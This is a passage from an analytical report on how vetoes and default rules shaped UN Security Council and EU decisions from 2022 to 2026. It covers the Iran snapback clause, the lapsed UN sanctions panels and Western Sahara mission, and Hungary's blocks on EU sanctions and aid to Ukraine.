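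The Assembly achieved more where willing governments could carry out its recommendations without the warring state's cooperation. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set one up in The Hague six months later. The Assembly had created a similar register in 2006 for damage from the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. The Ukraine register collects claims and evidence but cannot make Russia pay. In December 2025 more than thirty governments signed a convention to create a commission to rule on the claims.

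Palestine's supporters took a similar course. After the United States vetoed Palestine's membership, the Assembly gave it additional rights in Assembly meetings but could not admit it without the Council's recommendation. The Assembly also called for a conference on a two-state solution, which met in New York in July 2025. In September it endorsed the conference's declaration by 142 votes to 10, and within two weeks Britain, France, Canada and Australia had recognised a Palestinian state. Recognition needed no Council vote and did not change who controlled the territory.

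### The two wars in late 2026

Resolution 2803 proved harder to carry out than to adopt. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Israel first agreed to admit part of the stabilisation force on 29 November 2026, just over a year after the Council authorised it, and only for a pilot limited to disarming Hamas. In July, Hamas had accepted a plan to give up its weapons and hand over the government of Gaza. Local health authorities counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began. About 1.36 million people, or 65% of the population, were living in tents and makeshift shelters.

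Earlier that month, the Board of Peace had warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk (Arab News, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*, 2026). On 30 November the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, blamed both Hamas and Israel for the delays. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Council that Hamas still had to disarm, and urged Israel to admit the civilian administration that the Board had created to run Gaza. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denied causing delays and accused Hamas of violating its commitments. *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (Lee and Magdy, 2026) describes months of American pressure behind Israel's decision on the force. After getting the resolution it wanted, the United States still had to bargain with Israel, the ally its vetoes had protected.

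The Council mostly listens to briefings on Ukraine. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* lists ten between February and September 2026, along with informal meetings called by Russia and its critics, but no vote on a resolution. In June a Ukrainian official warned that Kyiv might revise its offer of a ceasefire along the front line unless the Council called for a full and unconditional end to the fighting, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine may recalibrate its offer of ceasefire with Russia, envoy tells UN* (2026).

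Members disagree about who is responsible for the escalation. In *Ukraine* (2026), its preview of a meeting that July, Security Council Report expected the European members and the United States to condemn Russia's attacks, and China, Pakistan and others to urge both sides to show restraint. It said Russia was likely to argue that it aimed at military and industrial targets and that the Council ignored Ukrainian strikes on Russian territory.

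Those strikes have a growing civilian toll. Russian authorities reported 443 civilians killed in Russia from January to August, a figure the UN's political chief cited to the Council (DiCarlo (2026), *USG DiCarlo's remarks to the Security Council on Ukraine*). The toll in Ukraine is far higher. The UN has verified at least 17,968 civilian deaths there since February 2022 and thinks the true number is probably much larger, according to a briefing to the Council on 9 November (Gotoh (2026), *Remarks by Director for Europe and Central Asia Division*).

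Nebenzya said the same day that the Council's regular meetings on Ukraine did not help to settle the conflict, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Небензя*, 2026). Russia's own vetoes are a large part of the reason, but diplomacy has moved elsewhere. The American First Lady, Pope Leo XIV, the two countries' human rights ombudspersons and others helped bring about the longest local ceasefire since 2022, which lasted six days in the southern town of Oleshky. On 10 and 11 November, Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi. They agreed on a prisoner exchange but made no breakthrough on territory, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026).

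## Iran, North Korea and Western Sahara: what happens when a mandate runs out

The fighting continued after Russia vetoed draft resolutions on Ukraine and the United States vetoed drafts on Gaza. Other Security Council decisions have an expiry date. The Council usually sends peacekeepers or sanctions investigators for a year or less, and they must then stop work unless the Council renews their mandate. A permanent member can therefore end a mandate it once voted for by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with Syrian aid. Under the deadline the Council agreed for Iran in 2015, by contrast, sanctions would return if it adopted nothing.

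| Measure and date of vote | If the Council adopted nothing | Yes–no–abstain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea sanctions panel, March 2024 | The panel would close | 13–1–1, Russian veto | The panel closed |
| Relief from sanctions on Iran, September 2025 | The sanctions would return | 4–9–2, twice | The sanctions returned |
| Iran sanctions panel, September 2026 | The panel would close | 11–2–2, Russian and Chinese vetoes | The panel closed |
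| Western Sahara mission, October 2026 | The mission would end | American draft: Russian veto. Russian draft: 3–1–11 | The mission ended |

### How the snapback clause worked

Under the July 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU agreed to lift sanctions, including those in six Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes if Iran broke the deal.

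Their solution was a clause known as snapback. The Council adopted it unanimously as part of Resolution 2231, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It has four steps:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
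2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the complaining state reports within the 30 days that the problem is solved, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

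New sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto. Under this clause, continued relief from sanctions had to meet that threshold instead. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the draft, but could not use its veto to keep them off. Any seven of the fifteen members could also bring them back by not voting for relief. Refusing to hold the vote would not have helped Iran's supporters, because the sanctions would return if the Council failed to adopt a resolution for any reason.

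The clause gave Britain and France something close to a right of initiative, because either could restore the sanctions without any other government's help by filing a complaint and, if necessary, vetoing the draft. Germany could also file a complaint, but it had no seat on the Council and would have had to rely on others to defeat the draft.

Russia and China accepted these terms in 2015 as part of a deal that lifted the sanctions. If sanctions returned, they would not apply to contracts companies had already signed under the deal, and the whole resolution, including this clause, would expire in October 2025. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council there were "reliable filters" for settling disagreements.

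Resolution 2231 also reversed the default in Iran's favour for some nuclear projects with other countries. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed each proposal, and its recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A permanent member could protect an approved project by vetoing the rejection.

### The complaint and votes of 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most Council members held that it had given up the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, waited to trigger it until weeks before the clause expired.

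On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in breach of a separate agreement that lets inspectors check its nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes uranium particles at undeclared sites that Iran had never credibly explained, and concludes that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. Nineteen members voted in favour, eleven abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). No board member has a veto, so Russia and China could not block the finding. The next day Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States later struck Iranian nuclear sites.

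Snapback required a complaint under the nuclear deal, so the board's finding did not trigger it. The three European governments submitted one on 28 August. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

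Iran responded in part. On 9 September it agreed with the IAEA on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the agreement set no dates, and the Europeans continued with the process. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, had already submitted the required draft.

On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. Every member voted the same way again (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned at midnight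 GMT at the end of 27 September.

Both drafts failed without a veto because each was five votes short of the required nine. The clause still decided the result. If the nine governments that voted against relief had needed to propose new sanctions instead, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed their draft.

### What the restored sanctions changed

The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict work on ballistic missiles. The UN Secretariat treats them as back in force and has restored the official list of sanctioned people and companies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Snapback thus restored obligations on all 193 UN member states despite opposition from two permanent members, who could have vetoed an ordinary Council resolution.

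Russia and China do not accept that the snapback happened. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September. In a joint letter with Iran, the two governments argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had sided with the United States after it left the deal, kept some of their own sanctions and failed to exhaust the deal's procedures for settling disputes. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and Iran's nuclear programme is no longer a matter for the Council.

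The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. As Britain pointed out, it requires only a complaint about what a party "believes" to be significant non-performance, and it merely encourages the parties to try the deal's own procedures. Russia and China have a better argument from fairness, since a party that has not kept its own promises is in a weak position to enforce someone else's. But the resolution contains no such condition, and it names no court or other body to settle the dispute, so each side acts on its own reading.

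This dispute has hampered the sanctions committee most. Snapback revived the committee, which includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, but it did not meet in its first six months. It let through nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions (Security Council Report's *Iran*, 2026). In April 2026 the two apparently blocked an American request to update the sanctions list (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees that year.

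Russia and China could not keep Iran off the agenda, because that is a procedural question and the veto does not apply. In March and June 2026 they forced votes on whether to meet about the committee, and lost both by eleven votes to two. The Council held both meetings, but they could not make the committee work.

Snapback has not brought inspectors back to Iran's enriched uranium either. Iran cancelled its September agreement with the IAEA after the agency's board passed another critical resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the board noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for a year (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). That resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Associated Press reports that before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms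 of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

Snapback is not to blame for all of this. Inspectors lost access after the June 2025 strikes, before the Europeans complained, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. But the clause had a visible weakness from the start. Resolution 2231 notes Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring its commitments under the deal. The threat of snapback may have given Iran a reason to comply, and probably helped to produce the September agreement on inspections, but once the Europeans had used it, they had little left to threaten Iran with at the UN.

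Enforcement also depends on the governments that objected. If Russia or China sells Iran weapons, it can veto any attempt by the Council to punish it. Reversing the default changed what the law requires, but the sanctions still depend on each state applying them at home.

### The panels on North Korea and Iran

The Council often appoints a panel of experts to investigate who is breaking its sanctions. The panel for North Korea was created in 2009 and needed renewal every year. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

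The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they survived. During the negotiations Russia and China had pressed for the sanctions themselves to need annual renewal. If the other members had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later with a single vote. It had already done this in Mali, where the sanctions did expire annually and a Russian veto ended them in August 2023. (EU sanctions on Russia carry a similar risk, because all 27 governments have to renew them every six months.)

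Russia had a direct interest in closing the North Korea panel, which was investigating Russian conduct. The panel's last report confirmed several Russian breaches of the sanctions, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of both governments. Russia argued that the sanctions had become outdated and that the panel served Western interests.

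In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the work. It published its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, in May 2025. No opponent can veto the team's renewal or hold up its findings. But it has no UN mandate, and all its members already favoured strict enforcement, so governments that distrust them can dismiss its reports more easily than those of the old panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts.

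Snapback revived a similar panel for Iran, but with the one-year term it had before 2015. The sanctions committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to end the sanctions or the committee, but they could block the panel's renewal, and did so on 17 September 2026, nine days before its mandate ran out.

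The Council lost less in the vote than it might seem, because the panel had never had any members. Appointing experts takes consensus, and the Council had been unable to agree on any for a year, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed candidates, but Russia and China rejected them. This acted as a second veto, which had already stopped the panel's work before the vote formally ended it. Even if the renewal had passed, Russia and China could have kept rejecting candidates.

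The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of blocking experts who would have exposed the two countries' dealings with Iran. She said similar obstruction had delayed or prevented appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic. China's delegate blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

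Britain told the General Assembly on 1 October that the sanctions still bound every state but that the Council would find it harder to oversee them without a panel (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Liberia had proposed in June that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime. Anadolu Agency reports that the United States gave up trying to establish the panel within the committee and said it would focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated. By 1 October, according to Massoud (2026), the United States was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. The monitoring team for North Korea is one possible model.

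### The end of the Western Sahara mission

In the sanctions cases, the members that cast the vetoes wanted the panels to end. The peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ended even though both drafts before the Council in October 2026 would have extended it, the American one for six months and the Russian one for a year.

The UN had sent the mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, the independence movement of the territory's Sahrawi people, and to help prepare a referendum. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, so the referendum never took place, and in 2020 the Polisario declared the ceasefire over. In 2025 the Council backed Morocco's offer of autonomy as the basis for talks. The American draft of 2026 went further. It called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the "only feasible solution", and the political mission it proposed would not have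 prepared for a referendum.

This made the two extensions very different for Russia, which, like China, has long favoured a vote with independence as an option. The Polisario thanked Russia for its veto. Lederer reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, blamed the mission's end on the members that had not supported his draft. He was partly right, since eleven of them abstained, but his own veto had stopped the American extension.

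An expiry date usually pushes members to compromise, because most of them want the work to continue. This one did not, apparently because Russia and the United States each preferred losing the mission to accepting the other's terms. Morocco, which controls most of the territory, also had little reason to regret the outcome. Its royal palace responded by declaring the UN political process suspended and asking the Council to drop the conflict from its agenda.

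The Council did not replace the mission's ceasefire observers. The UN still has an envoy for the conflict, Staffan de Mistura, and the United States said it would keep working with him and both parties. The veto kept the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty, but it also helped end the mission that was supposed to prepare the alternative.

### The Strait of Hormuz draft

The rival drafts on Western Sahara were public, so it is fairly easy to see what each side refused. Concessions made before a vote usually leave less evidence, though the successive versions of a draft on the Strait of Hormuz did become known.

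Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas, after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's strikes on neighbouring states and its threats to shipping, with Russia and China abstaining. Bahrain then began drafting a second resolution on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. Kuwait later told the General Assembly that the draft went through six versions in nearly three weeks (United Nations' *General Assembly*, 2026).

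An early draft of the resolution invoked Chapter VII of the Charter and would have authorised force to reopen the strait. According to Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the sponsors removed that because they feared a veto. A later draft still allowed "all necessary defensive measures", including in Iranian and Omani waters. The final text only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships, and demanded that Iran stop attacking vessels. On 7 April eleven members voted for it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it anyway, according to UN News.

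Press reports at the time also named France among the members opposed to authorising force, so Russia and China may not have been solely responsible for the changes. This is still unusually good evidence of a pocket veto, because the versions show what the sponsors gave up and Interfax's account explains why.

The concessions did not win Russia's consent. Its delegate told the Assembly that removing Chapter VII "did not solve this problem", because governments could still use the vague wording to justify attacks on Iran. He cited the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya as a warning. Russia and China also objected that the draft blamed Iran without mentioning the American and Israeli attacks that had started the war, an objection that the softer wording on force did not address.

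The failed draft would probably have changed little at sea. States did not need the Council's encouragement to escort their own ships, and Iran had already ignored one resolution on the subject. Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on the day of the veto, and Russia and China later claimed that their votes had helped create the conditions for it. The timing is weak evidence for this, since talks must already have been well advanced when the Council voted.

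Bahrain and the United States had another draft ready by 8 May, this one on clearing mines from the strait. It had 138 co-sponsors, but Russia and China had concerns about it too, and by the start of June the Council had not scheduled a vote.

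## Hungary and EU foreign policy, 2022 to 2026

All 27 EU governments must agree to renew sanctions on Russia, which gives each of them a chance to bargain. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 until spring 2026, used that chance more than any other EU leader. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he delayed sanctions, loans, money for weapons and Ukraine's application to join the EU, and he often got something in return for giving way. Robert Fico, who returned to power in Slovakia in October 2023, sometimes joined him.

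### What Hungary and Slovakia held up

The EU adopted its first five sanctions packages in about six weeks, with Hungary's consent. The delays began with the sixth, which banned Russian oil. The table lists the main blocks, all by Hungary alone unless otherwise noted.

| Decision | How long the block lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth sanctions package | About four weeks, to 3 June 2022 | An exemption for oil that arrives by pipeline |
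| €18 billion in loans to Ukraine | About a week in December 2022 | A deal on EU funds withheld from Hungary |
| Repayments for weapons sent to Ukraine | May 2023 to at least October 2025 | Nothing by then, though the EU found other money for arms |
| Opening of accession talks | One summit, December 2023 | Orbán left the room |
| €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | Seven weeks, to 1 February 2024 | Pressure from other leaders |
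| Eighteenth sanctions package (Slovakia) | Several weeks, to 18 July 2025 | Assurances about gas supplies |
| First group of accession chapters | About a year, to June 2026 | A new Hungarian government and a deal on minority rights |
| Twentieth sanctions package (with Slovakia) | Two months, to April 2026 | The return of Russian oil |
| €90 billion loan to Ukraine | About two months, to April 2026 | The return of Russian oil, after Orbán lost an election |

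Hungary gets most of its crude oil through the Druzhba pipeline, which runs from Russia across Ukraine. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a ban on Russian oil on 4 May 2022, Orbán compared it to an atomic bomb dropped on the Hungarian economy. At the end of the month, EU leaders agreed to ban seaborne oil and exempt the pipeline, with no end date. Hungary then held out for a few more days until the other members removed Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, from the proposed sanctions list.

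Hungary's longest block was on military aid to Ukraine. Through the European Peace Facility, a fund, EU governments repay each other part of the cost of arms they give to Ukraine. In May 2023 Hungary stopped a payment of €500 million and demanded that Ukraine remove OTP, a Hungarian bank, from a list of "international sponsors of war". Ukraine removed OTP that autumn, but Hungary kept blocking payments. By October 2025 some €6 billion had gone unpaid for more than a year, according to Social Europe's *Could Ukraine's Reparations Loan End The EU's Paralysing Foreign Policy Veto?* (2025).

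Hungary also blocked or weakened EU statements critical of Russia, China, Egypt, Georgia and Israel, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2022 Hungary blocked the EU from leading a resolution to set up UN monitoring of human rights in Russia, so the other 26 member states presented it themselves. Human Rights Watch adds that the EU's diplomatic service, expecting vetoes, tends to propose unambitious texts from the start. Like pocket vetoes in the Security Council, these effects are hard to count.

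### Why consent to a renewal is valuable

Until 2026 the EU had to renew its sanctions on Russia every six months, on two cycles. The economic sanctions were due to expire at the end of January and July, and the asset freezes and travel bans on listed people and organisations in mid-March and mid-September. Any member government therefore had four chances a year to end some of the sanctions by withholding its consent.

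The EU's sanctions list lapses unless every member state agrees to renew it, which favours a government that objects. If it lapsed, thousands of people would regain access to their money at once, and the EU might not be able to freeze it again before they moved it. Orbán would have minded this much less than most other EU leaders, so those leaders had reason to take his threats seriously.

Viktor Orbán used the January 2025 deadline for renewing sanctions on Russia to demand help with energy, after Ukraine had stopped carrying Russian gas to central Europe. He dropped his objection when the Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March he got several people taken off the EU's sanctions list, including Russia's sports minister and a sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov. In September 2025 governments again renewed the list only after a compromise, reached on 12 September,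 three days before the deadline, according to RFE/RL's *Compromise Reached As EU Approves Blacklist Rollover For 6 Months*.

A government can also trade its consent on one subject for gains on another. In December 2022, Hungary was blocking the €18 billion loan and a minimum tax on large companies while the other governments were deciding how much EU money to withhold from it over corruption. Hungary lifted both vetoes. In return, the others reduced the planned suspension from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion and approved Hungary's €5.8 billion recovery plan, with conditions on the payments.

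How much a government can demand in return for its consent depends partly on how easily the others can act without it. In December 2022 the other 26 member states could have guaranteed the loan themselves, but this would have been slower because some would have needed their parliaments' approval. They have no such alternative for renewing sanctions across the whole EU.

### December 2023: €10 billion, €50 billion and an empty chair

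By late 2023 the Commission was withholding roughly €30 billion from Hungary over corruption, the independence of its courts and other concerns. Ukraine wanted the EU to open accession talks and to provide €50 billion in aid for 2024 to 2027, with €33 billion in loans and €17 billion in grants. Both decisions required unanimity, and so Orbán's consent. The aid required it because the money would come from an amended long-term EU budget.

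Before the leaders met that December, Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), said that Hungary's funds and Ukraine's aid were separate matters, but became linked if the EU insisted on amending its budget.

On 13 December, the day before the summit, the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms were good enough for it to start claiming up to €10.2 billion. About €20 billion remained frozen. The next day, when the leaders discussed whether to open accession talks with Ukraine, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested that Orbán leave the room. He did, and the other 26 agreed to open the talks. As in the Security Council, an absence does not block a decision. Orbán could tell Hungarian voters that he had taken no part. He also pointed out that Hungary would have about 75 more chances to stop Ukraine's accession.

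That night he vetoed the €50 billion. In a radio interview the next morning, he said that if the others wanted to amend the budget, Hungary would use the opportunity to ask for all of its money, not just half or a quarter.

The other governments spent the next seven weeks preparing to lend to Ukraine without Hungary. Some talked of suspending Hungary's voting rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty. The Financial Times reported on a document by EU officials that described how permanently cutting off Hungary's EU funds could frighten investors and weaken its currency. On 1 February 2024 Orbán gave way almost as soon as the leaders met. He got a yearly debate on the aid and a possible review after two years, but no more money.

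It is hard to prove that the €10.2 billion was a payment for the accession talks. The Commission denied it, and Hungary had passed the judicial reforms in May, well before the summit. But the European Parliament thought the reforms inadequate and took the Commission to court over the decision. *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Goldmann and Alemanno, Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the release of EU funds as the most notable concession Hungary extracted. Given the timing, this is the more likely reading, although the reforms gave the Commission a legal reason to release the money.

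Orbán did much worse in February, probably because the other member states could now replace Hungary's share of a loan, whereas formally opening accession talks had required him at least not to object.

### Hungary's own case

Orbán argued that the sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia and that sending weapons prolonged the war. He opposed Ukraine's membership, saying it would bring the war into the EU. He also accused Ukraine of restricting the language and schooling of the Hungarian minority in its westernmost region, Transcarpathia. The European Conservative's *Spain Backs Restricting Member States' Veto Power* adds the constitutional argument that, for countries like Hungary, the veto protects national sovereignty and keeps larger members from overruling smaller ones.

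Some of Hungary's argument was well founded. Hungary has no coast, and its main refinery was built for Russian crude, so a sudden oil ban in 2022 would have cost it more than it cost most other members. The argument was weaker by 2026, because Hungary had had four years to adapt and a pipeline from Croatia offered another route, although the Hungarian oil company disputed the pipeline's capacity.

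Orbán's complaint about minority rights looks more sincere in hindsight than it did at the time, because the government that replaced his made it too. His demands on military aid look less sincere, because the payments stayed blocked for at least two years after Ukraine met the demand about the bank. Neither oil nor the minority explains why Hungary also blocked statements about Georgia and Egypt.

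### Acting without Hungary

The mildest way to avoid a veto is constructive abstention, by which a state lets a decision pass without having to apply it. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, abstained in February 2022 when the EU first agreed to pay for weapons for Ukraine, and they contributed to non-lethal supplies instead. Hungary used the same procedure that October to abstain on a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Constructive abstention works when a government wants to stay out of something, but not when it wants something in return for its consent, because it then has no reason to abstain.

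In 2024 the EU decided to spend the profits from frozen Russian assets mainly on arms for Ukraine. Hungary had abstained from the earlier decision to set the profits aside, so the EU's foreign-policy chief, Josep Borrell, argued that it had no say in how the others spent them. The first €1.4 billion went ahead that summer. Goldmann and Alemanno note that since March 2025 the European Council's president has issued summit statements on Ukraine in the name of 26 members rather than all 27.

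The largest workaround concerned Russian assets. In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, of which €185 billion is held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, according to Euronews (2025). The freeze was part of the economic sanctions, which had to be renewed every six months, so one member state's refusal could have returned all the money to Russia. In autumn 2024 Hungary blocked a plan to extend the renewal period to 36 months.

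On 12 December 2025 the other governments changed the legal basis of the freeze. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) cites Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Council to adopt emergency measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies of goods such as energy run short. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that these measures need only a qualified majority, whereas sanctions need unanimity. The regulation therefore passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

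The regulation also changed the default outcome. The assets would previously have gone back to Russia unless all 27 governments agreed every six months to keep them frozen, but now they stay frozen until a qualified majority decides otherwise. The change resembles the snapback clause on Iran, except that Russia and China voted for snapback and Hungary opposed this change.

The European Commission justified using Article 122 by citing the economic harm that Russia's actions were causing inside the EU, and argued that the regulation and the existing sanctions had different aims. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that adopting it by majority violates the treaties. This objection is serious because EU judges decide which article applies by looking at what a measure does as well as its stated aim, and the regulation keeps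 frozen the same assets that the sanctions had frozen. In the Commission's favour, the sudden return of €210 billion to Russia would have had economic consequences for the EU too.

The Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) suggests that states that strongly opposed the move may block later decisions that need unanimity. It also notes that Article 122 gives little democratic control because it leaves out the European Parliament. A majority that gets around a government's veto on one subject will still need that government's consent on others.

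Governments similarly treated the regulation phasing out Russian gas as trade policy and adopted it under Article 207, which also requires only a qualified majority. Goldmann and Alemanno would like governments to do this more often, including for sanctions. The treaties limit this approach, because each measure needs a plausible connection to the article the Council cites.

### The €90 billion loan

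The Commission had hoped to use the frozen assets to finance a loan of about €140 billion, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium, where most of the assets are, feared that it would have to compensate Russia if a court ruled against the scheme. At a summit on 18 and 19 December 2025, EU leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets, €60 billion of it for military needs and €30 billion for Ukraine's budget.

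Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed to the loan on condition that they would not have to pay for it. The other 24 member states arranged it through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets a group of at least nine go ahead without the rest. But the EU budget would guarantee the borrowing, which required an amendment to the long-term budget, and all 27 had to approve that amendment. Orbán could therefore still veto the amendment, even though he had secured Hungary's exemption from the costs.

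He used it within weeks. In late January, damage to the Druzhba pipeline, which Ukraine attributed to a Russian attack, cut off oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Both governments accused Ukraine of being slow to repair it. In late February they blocked the twentieth sanctions package, which the EU had meant to announce on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, and Hungary also blocked the budget amendment. Kyiv Post's *EU Approves €90B Ukraine Loan, New Russia Sanctions* reports that Hungary wanted the pipeline repaired and the oil flowing before it released the loan, and that Slovakia wanted the same before it approved the sanctions.

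On 16 March the presidents of the Commission and the European Council wrote to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy about the dispute, according to Gwara Media's *EU approves €90 billion loan to Ukraine*. On 12 April Orbán lost a parliamentary election to Péter Magyar, a conservative and former member of Orbán's party. The oil began flowing again on 22 April, and both governments dropped their vetoes the same day. The Council adopted the loan and the sanctions in writing on the morning of 23 April, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU approves €90bn loan for Ukraine and adopts 20th sanctions package* (2026).

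Orbán lifted the block while he was still in office, on the day Ukraine met his stated condition, although many people credit the election with ending it. The election probably made lifting it easier, since he no longer had a campaign to fight and his successor was likely to approve the loan anyway. But Slovakia, where the government had not changed, gave way at the same time, which suggests that the oil mattered at least as much as the election.

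Ukraine could draw €45 billion of the loan in 2026. The Sofia Globe's *Council of the EU approves 90 billion euro support loan to Ukraine* breaks this down into €28.3 billion for defence production and two payments of €8.35 billion each for the government's other needs.

### Late, and with exemptions

The vetoes stopped very little, judging by what the EU adopted. By mid-2026 it had adopted 20 packages of sanctions since the invasion, according to EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), and had never let the main sanctions lapse. Ukraine received the €18 billion, the €50 billion and, after a delay, approval for the €90 billion. Human Rights Watch, which firmly opposes the veto, acknowledges that the 27 member states have also agreed on sanctions and other measures over Belarus, Myanmar, Venezuela and several other countries.

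The vetoes delayed EU measures and weakened them. Delays of one or two months gave Russian companies time to move money and find other suppliers, though nobody can say how much they gained. The pipeline exemption, granted to end one veto, kept Russian oil flowing to Hungary and Slovakia for years after the rest of the EU had largely given it up. That trade then gave the two governments a reason to block the loan and sanctions in 2026.

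The €6 billion in blocked weapons payments is the clearest loss, but it is less than 4% of total European support for Ukraine, which Social Europe puts at €167 billion from 2022 to October 2025. The fund was repaying governments for arms, many of which they had already sent. The block mainly hurt the governments that had given most, and may have discouraged them from giving more.

Even without Hungary, some packages might have been delayed or weakened, because other governments also wanted exemptions and could let Orbán take the blame for objecting. His departure made it possible to see how much of the difficulty he had caused.

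### Other governments' vetoes, before and after Orbán

Governments were blocking EU foreign policy in this way long before the war. After a fraudulent presidential election in Belarus in August 2020, all 27 governments supported sanctions on those responsible, but Cyprus withheld its consent through September over an unrelated dispute. It wanted the EU to act against Turkey for drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. Britain and Canada imposed their own sanctions on Belarus before the EU did. Cyprus gave way at a summit that ended on 2 October, in return for a warning to Turkey that the EU might use sanctions.

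Greece stopped an EU statement on human rights in China in 2017, a year after a Chinese company bought control of its largest port. Bulgaria kept North Macedonia from starting accession talks from 2020 to 2022 in a dispute over language and history. More recently, Germany has blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians. Goldmann and Alemanno use the German case to argue that the voting rule is the problem, because it rewards whichever government has the greatest stake in a question.

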